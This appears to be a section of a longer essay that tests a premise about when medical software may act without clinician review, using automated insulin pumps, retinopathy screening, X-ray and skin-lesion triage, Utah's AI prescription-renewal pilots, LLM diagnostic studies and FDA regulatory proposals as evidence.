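Several medical products already act on patients without a clinician approving each case. Some insulin pumps adjust doses overnight, and software in some primary care clinics determines who needs to see an eye specialist. The advisory argument implies that neither should be allowed. If they work well, premise 1, which sets the conditions for acting without review, is too strict.

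### Insulin pumps that set their own doses

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to take it for life. An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump and a control program. Control-IQ, a widely used program from the American company Tandem, receives a sensor reading every five minutes. It estimates how much recently delivered insulin is still active and predicts glucose half an hour ahead, and this prediction determines what the pump does next.

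| Predicted glucose (mmol/L) | Pump's response |
|---|---|
| Below 3.9 | Stops the background flow of insulin |
| 3.9 to 6.2 | Slows it |
| 6.2 to 8.9 | Keeps the person's usual rate |
| Above 8.9 | Speeds it up |
| Above 10.0 | Can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour |

The pump makes these changes without anyone's approval. The extra dose is only 60% of the calculated requirement, because insulin keeps working for hours and the pump cannot take it back. If later readings show that the dose was too small, the pump gives more. The person still has to enter meals, and a clinician helps choose the usual rates. If the sensor signal drops out for about 20 minutes, the pump goes back to those rates.

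Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 or over to Control-IQ or to a sensor and pump without automatic control. Over six months, time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at about 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about two and a half hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the tubing that delivers insulin failed.

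A second system, the iLet, starts with even less information about the patient, only body weight, and adjusts its doses from the readings that follow. In a 13-week randomized trial with 326 participants, published in 2022, it also increased time in range by 11 percentage points compared with usual care.

These systems use at most a partial model of glucose and insulin, like the one described earlier, and make up for what it omits by measuring again five minutes later. Measuring again doesn't help if the measurements are wrong. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors gave falsely low readings, and said the fault might have contributed to 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths worldwide. Those reports covered all users, including people who inject insulin by hand. An automated pump that received such readings would withhold insulin the person needed, and the next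 reading would not correct the mistake.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina for years before a person notices. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets a primary care clinic test for this damage without an eye doctor. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software rejects any that are too poor to use. It then reports whether it detected more than mild retinopathy. Patients with a positive result should see a specialist, and those with a negative result should repeat the test in 12 months. The FDA authorized the software in April 2018.

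The pivotal trial, by Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The researchers compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading center, which used more detailed photographs and scans. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% the researchers had set in advance. The software gave a result for 96% of patients.

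If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, software this accurate will refer 87 of them to an eye doctor and tell the other 13 to return in a year. It will also refer 84 people who do not have the disease, so about half of its referrals will be unnecessary. The eye doctor can identify those false alarms, but nobody will check the 13 missed patients until their next test.

Results outside such trials have varied. Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven screening algorithms from five companies on photographs of nearly 24,000 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and specificity from 60% to 84%. Some of the software did much worse on these ordinary clinic photographs than a buyer would expect. The researchers did not name the products, so readers cannot determine IDx-DR's accuracy from these results.

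The case for autonomous screening rests on access as well as accuracy. In a trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024), 164 people aged 8 to 21 received either an autonomous AI exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed an exam, compared with 22% of the second group within six months. At those completion rates, a test with 87% sensitivity would find 87 of 100 people with retinopathy, while a perfect examination by referral would find 22. Many of these patients would otherwise go unexamined, whereas the case for advisory software assumes that the alternative is software checked by a clinician.

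### Clearing normal X-rays and harmless skin lesions

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a report only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and leaves every other image to a radiologist.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the software on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It held back 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays for a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and missed only one of the 617 with a critical finding. It would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, sparing radiologists about 8% of all the X-rays.

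The sensitivity makes the software look safer than it would have been for the patients it handled alone. It would have cleared 130 X-rays, the 120 normal ones and the ten abnormal ones it missed, so about one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong. Most of these patients were already in poor health. In a clinic where only 20% of X-rays were abnormal, about one in 125 cleared X-rays would be abnormal at the same error rates. The radiologists' original reports had missed far more abnormalities than the software did, though many of the ones they missed were minor. In a later study with different software, Plesner's team found that the AI's misses were on average more serious for patients than the radiologists'.

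DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, does a similar job for skin lesions that might be cancer. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens. If the software classifies it as harmless, a hospital that uses DERM autonomously can discharge the patient without a dermatologist looking at the picture. Suspicious lesions go to a specialist, as do lesions in places the software can't assess, such as under a nail.

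Skin Analytics says DERM is right 99.8% of the time when it rules out cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. Fewer than one in ten of the patients whom English doctors refer urgently for suspected skin cancer have it, so discharging patients at random would be right more than 90% of the time. By these figures, DERM misses two cancers per 1,000 discharges and dermatologists miss 11, a difference that would still matter a great deal if independent studies confirmed it. In 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended DERM for three years of use in England while hospitals collect more evidence, including on how well it works for people with black or brown skin.

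### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which software from Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, issues drug orders. The state lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from its rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene.

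The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The patient proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the name matches and reads off the drug and dose.
2. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an American network that carries prescription records. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
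3. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that are due.
4. If the answers fit the guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it refers her to a physician.

The software is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose. Its list of 191 drugs includes psychiatric medicines and birth control but no controlled substances, and the company left out all injectables. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a physician.

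Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that in August the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In Liu and Liu's terms, this put the pilot at A2, with permission to move to A3 later. News reports in January had described the pilot as AI renewing prescriptions without doctors, a stage it had not yet reached.

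Accounts of the later phases differ. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that in the second phase a clinician will review renewals soon after the software issues them, and in the third phase will review a random sample. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. Accounts also differ on when the first phase ends. The draft agreement requires advance review for the first 250 patients, whereas Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says the requirement is 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be much stricter. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, or one in 84, at 95% confidence.

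In May, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests and referred the other 28 to a physician. The reviewing physicians approved about 66 of the 72 and wanted more information about the other six. A second physician reviewed those six, and at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the 72 cases. Physicians considered about 19 of the 28 referrals justified and the other nine overly cautious.

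The 97% figure is less informative than the 91% from the first review. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the extra step could only raise the agreement rate. A second physician might also have doubted some of the 66 approved renewals. The physicians worked for Doctronic. They judged each case from what the software had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the state's medical board, adds that reviewers agree with the software about as often as with each other. That suggests many disagreements reflect ordinary differences in judgment, but it doesn't show how patients fared.

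About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that no serious safety incidents had been reported, and that the risk in cases of disagreement was minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

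Doctors have objected to the pilot from the start. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that they had learned of the agreement only afterward and asking the state to suspend it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes their main medical argument, that a renewal requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses and watch for side effects. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

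The board describes how doctors should renew prescriptions, but Doctronic's proposal says they often do so without any contact with the patient. If so, software that asks eight sets of questions every time could be more careful than current practice, though it may have less information about the patient. For example, the 68-year-old man with pneumonia might go home and later ask to renew a blood pressure drug that can harm weak kidneys. The bottle does not show his kidney results, and he may not think to mention them. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and the state now lists better use of records among its improvements.

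Responsibility for harm is also unsettled. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a physician. But the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello, cited in TechTarget, finds the contract unclear about whether the company is accountable for injuries. She also warns of "scope creep," in which a company makes large changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny the original version faced.

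Utah announced three more pilots on October 5, 2026, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarizes. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. The third company, Nolla Health, lets software start a treatment. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a patient scans her face and enters her medical history, and the software grades her acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month.

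A 10% sample will miss most rare errors. If the software wrote 500 prescriptions a month and made a serious mistake in one out of 200, a physician who checked 50 would have a 22% chance of seeing any mistakes that month. This may be acceptable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but not for a blood thinner.

Utah also changed its process after the dispute over Doctronic. The state dropped two drugs from the company's list, and Nolla met the licensing board before receiving approval. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that outside evaluators will now assess the products. Mark Sendak, who led the Sepsis Watch study, is one of the evaluators' representatives.

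### How the counterexamples weaken premise 1

Each of these products has a narrow task and a short list of permitted actions, and hands over to a person or a preset routine when the input is unusual. The products differ in how quickly someone would notice a mistake.

| Product | Most it may do alone | When a mistake shows | What triggers a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Change the dose within limits | Minutes to hours | Lost sensor signal |
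| Eye screening | Postpone the next exam by a year | At the next exam | Unusable photographs |
| Chest X-ray software | Report an X-ray as normal | Up to months later | Any image not clearly normal |
| Skin lesion software | Rule out cancer and allow discharge | Up to months later | A suspicious or unsuitable lesion |
| Doctronic, in its third phase | Continue a drug for up to 90 days | Days to months, if anyone follows up | A changed dose, a complication or conflicting information |

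Only the insulin pump measures the result of its own actions. Developers of the imaging products can measure the software's error before it treats anyone, by having experts read the same images or by following the patients. Doctronic has neither advantage. So far, the only standard for a correct renewal is a physician's opinion, and the agreement relies on patients, pharmacists and physicians to report harm.

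An insulin pump meets neither of the conditions in premise 1. Its model covers only glucose and insulin, and nobody knows how large its error will be for a given person on a given night. Its use is justified because each adjustment is limited, a new measurement follows in five minutes, and randomized trials show that people do better with it. Eye screening has a measured error rate, but only for groups, so it does not satisfy premise 1 as written either. Rejecting eye screening for that reason would leave many people with no examination.

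These cases better fit a weaker premise, that software may act alone on a task if two conditions are met. Studies must show that its errors do less harm than current care, including in the groups of patients most likely to differ, and someone or something must detect failures before they do much damage. The insulin pumps are the most likely to meet this standard. Eye screening can meet it where a clinic has checked the software on the clinic's own photographs. The Utah pilots have not yet produced evidence that they meet it.

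Those who want software to stay advisory can point out that doctors had already made the important choices in some of these cases. Doctors diagnosed the diabetes and recommended the pump, and first prescribed the drug that Doctronic renews. The software acts within a plan that a clinician approved, as a nurse does when adjusting a drip under a doctor's instructions. But this doesn't apply to Nolla's acne prescriptions, and anyone who makes this argument accepts that a clinician need not approve each action.

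### Open-ended care

A stronger reply is that most of medicine is not like this. When the man with pneumonia arrived at the hospital, he was short of breath and nobody had yet diagnosed him. The possible causes ranged from a blood clot to anxiety, and the possible actions from sending him home to putting him on a ventilator. If a doctor chose badly, it might take days to find out, and the patient could not go back and have the other treatment. There was also no list of normal inputs that could be used to recognize an unusual one.

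The system described earlier, which writes a small model for each case, shows how hard that last problem is. Collins and colleagues found that its programs often assigned a high probability to "other," a category for every condition they had left out. The physician on the team objected that "other" is not a diagnosis and that its probability was much too high. In principle, the software could hand a case over to a doctor when "other" is highly probable, but here the high probability partly reflected how the researchers combined programs that listed different diseases.

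The strongest evidence that software can reason through open-ended cases is a 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues. They compared OpenAI's o1 series, 2024 language models that work through a problem at length before answering, with physicians and older models. On 143 difficult published cases, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78% of the time. On five cases about what to do next, it scored above 85%, compared with about 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using conventional resources.

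One experiment used the records of just under 80 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Researchers gave the model and two experienced physicians the same text at three points: on arrival, after the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing whether the model or a physician had written them. On arrival, when there was least information, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it for about two-thirds of patients, compared with roughly half for the physicians. By admission, the model was right for about four in five patients, and the better of the two physicians did nearly as well.

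Newer models are more capable than o1, so the claim that software cannot reason about complicated written cases is no longer plausible. But the study was retrospective, and the model treated no patients. It worked from text that triage nurses and doctors had written after seeing the patient, so it did not have to decide what to ask or notice signs such as blue lips. The graders compared diagnoses, but a model that names the right disease may still order a dangerous test. The study did not measure deaths, complications or unnecessary treatment, so it does not show whether acting on the diagnoses would have helped.

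Brodeur also helped lead a second study, in which researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested AMIE, Google's diagnostic AI chatbot, with real patients. Their 2026 report covered 100 adults who chatted by text with AMIE before urgent care appointments. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor. In 90% of cases, its list included the final diagnosis, which the researchers took from the patient's chart eight weeks later. Blinded reviewers rated AMIE's diagnoses and management plans about as highly as those of the primary care clinicians, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

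A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if it became unsafe, but never had to. By the same calculation as for the Utah renewals, 100 conversations without an incident are consistent with a true incident rate of up to 3%. The patients had volunteered and were well enough to type, and all then saw a clinician, who made the decisions. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether talking to AMIE improved care. It supports trying such software for taking histories, but provides no direct evidence about letting it treat patients.

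Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites the company's own study of 500 urgent care visits by video or phone. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The gap suggests that different diagnoses often led to the same treatment, as they might for two kinds of cold. This agreement is reassuring for common complaints, but it is little evidence of how the AI would handle the rare patient whose treatment depends on the exact diagnosis.

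### How regulators are approaching wider autonomy

The House bill on AI prescribing that Gershenson opposed is the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced that January. It would allow an AI system to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the product. Utah's pilots have the state's permission but not the FDA's. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and has made no visible progress since. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

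The FDA has moved further. On August 18, 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or other new content. A legal summary on Mondaq describes its proposal to rank each function of a device on two axes. The first axis, activity, has four positions, which correspond roughly to Liu and Liu's levels:

- Informational and non-directive: the software reports the risk of a future heart attack (A0).
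- Informational but action-directing: it strongly recommends going to an emergency room (A1).
- Action-taking under a professional's supervision (A2).
- Action-taking and fully autonomous (A3 and A4).

The second axis is how much harm a wrong output would cause if someone relied on it. Autonomously prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat would rank lower than autonomously ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, because that drug can cause fatal bleeding. The FDA may also rank laboratory-type measurements higher on this axis, even when they come with no instruction to act, because users often can't check them. Unlike the argument for keeping software advisory, this scheme allows every level of authority for at least some tasks.

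The agency also suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, because nobody can test every question a user might type. In the first stage, the maker would run benchmark tests of clinical knowledge, safety behavior and communication, the equivalent of board exams. The second stage would confirm that the device works under clinical conditions, as supervised practice does for a new doctor. Depending on the risk, the evidence could come from old records, a trial run in which nobody acts on the software's output, or a randomized trial. The maker would have to test the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

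The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a doctor who passes an exam has also spent years with patients, and examiners know roughly what a pass implies about her. Nobody has comparable experience judging what a pass implies about software. The second stage therefore matters more for software, and for the riskier autonomous functions it would have to include a trial.

Software can also change after approval. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many devices depend on another company's language model, which that company can update without asking the device maker. An update would violate the first condition for a reliable test result, which is that developers finalize the rule before testing it. The FDA suggests repeating the benchmarks periodically and having clinicians review samples of real use. In return, it is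 considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale. For an autonomous product, that would mean discovering some failures only after patients had received the wrong treatment.

The paper is not guidance and doesn't commit the agency to anything. Comments closed on October 19, 2026. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, which is compatible with the FDA's two axes. Its chief executive, John Whyte, was more skeptical about Utah's acne pilot. According to HealthDay, he said that AI tools shouldn't practice medicine on their own, and he doubted that any that did could meet the same high standards as people, as he said they would have to.

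Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports lawyers' doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and worries that regulators' roles will become confused. States license the people who practice medicine, so software that prescribes could fall under both state and FDA oversight, or neither. In January, the FDA said Utah's program was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Under one long-term idea in Utah's presentation to its medical board, the FDA would evaluate the software's training, and the state would supervise a "digital residency" and discipline the software afterward.

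Liu and Liu propose two documents that a hospital could use whichever regulator is responsible. An automation scope of practice records what the software may do and under what conditions, much as a hospital specifies which procedures each surgeon may perform. An autonomy safety case sets out the evidence that the software can do this safely in that deployment, and the remaining risks. If a condition that the safety case depends on is no longer met, the hospital would block the action, lower the software's level of authority or suspend it.

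The scope of practice for software that orders antibiotics might cover adults with uncomplicated pneumonia, normal kidneys and no drug allergies. The safety case would need local error rates for those patients and a plan for noticing treatment failures. If the laboratory changed its kidney test, the software would drop from A3 to A2 until someone rechecked it. The 68-year-old man would fall outside the scope because of his poor kidney function and childhood rash, so a doctor would choose his drug.

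Liu and Liu apply their scheme to documented systems and invented scenarios, but they say this does not show that any of the systems is safe. Independent researchers still have to test whether different people would assign the same system to the same level, how much work the documents would create, and whether patients would be better off.
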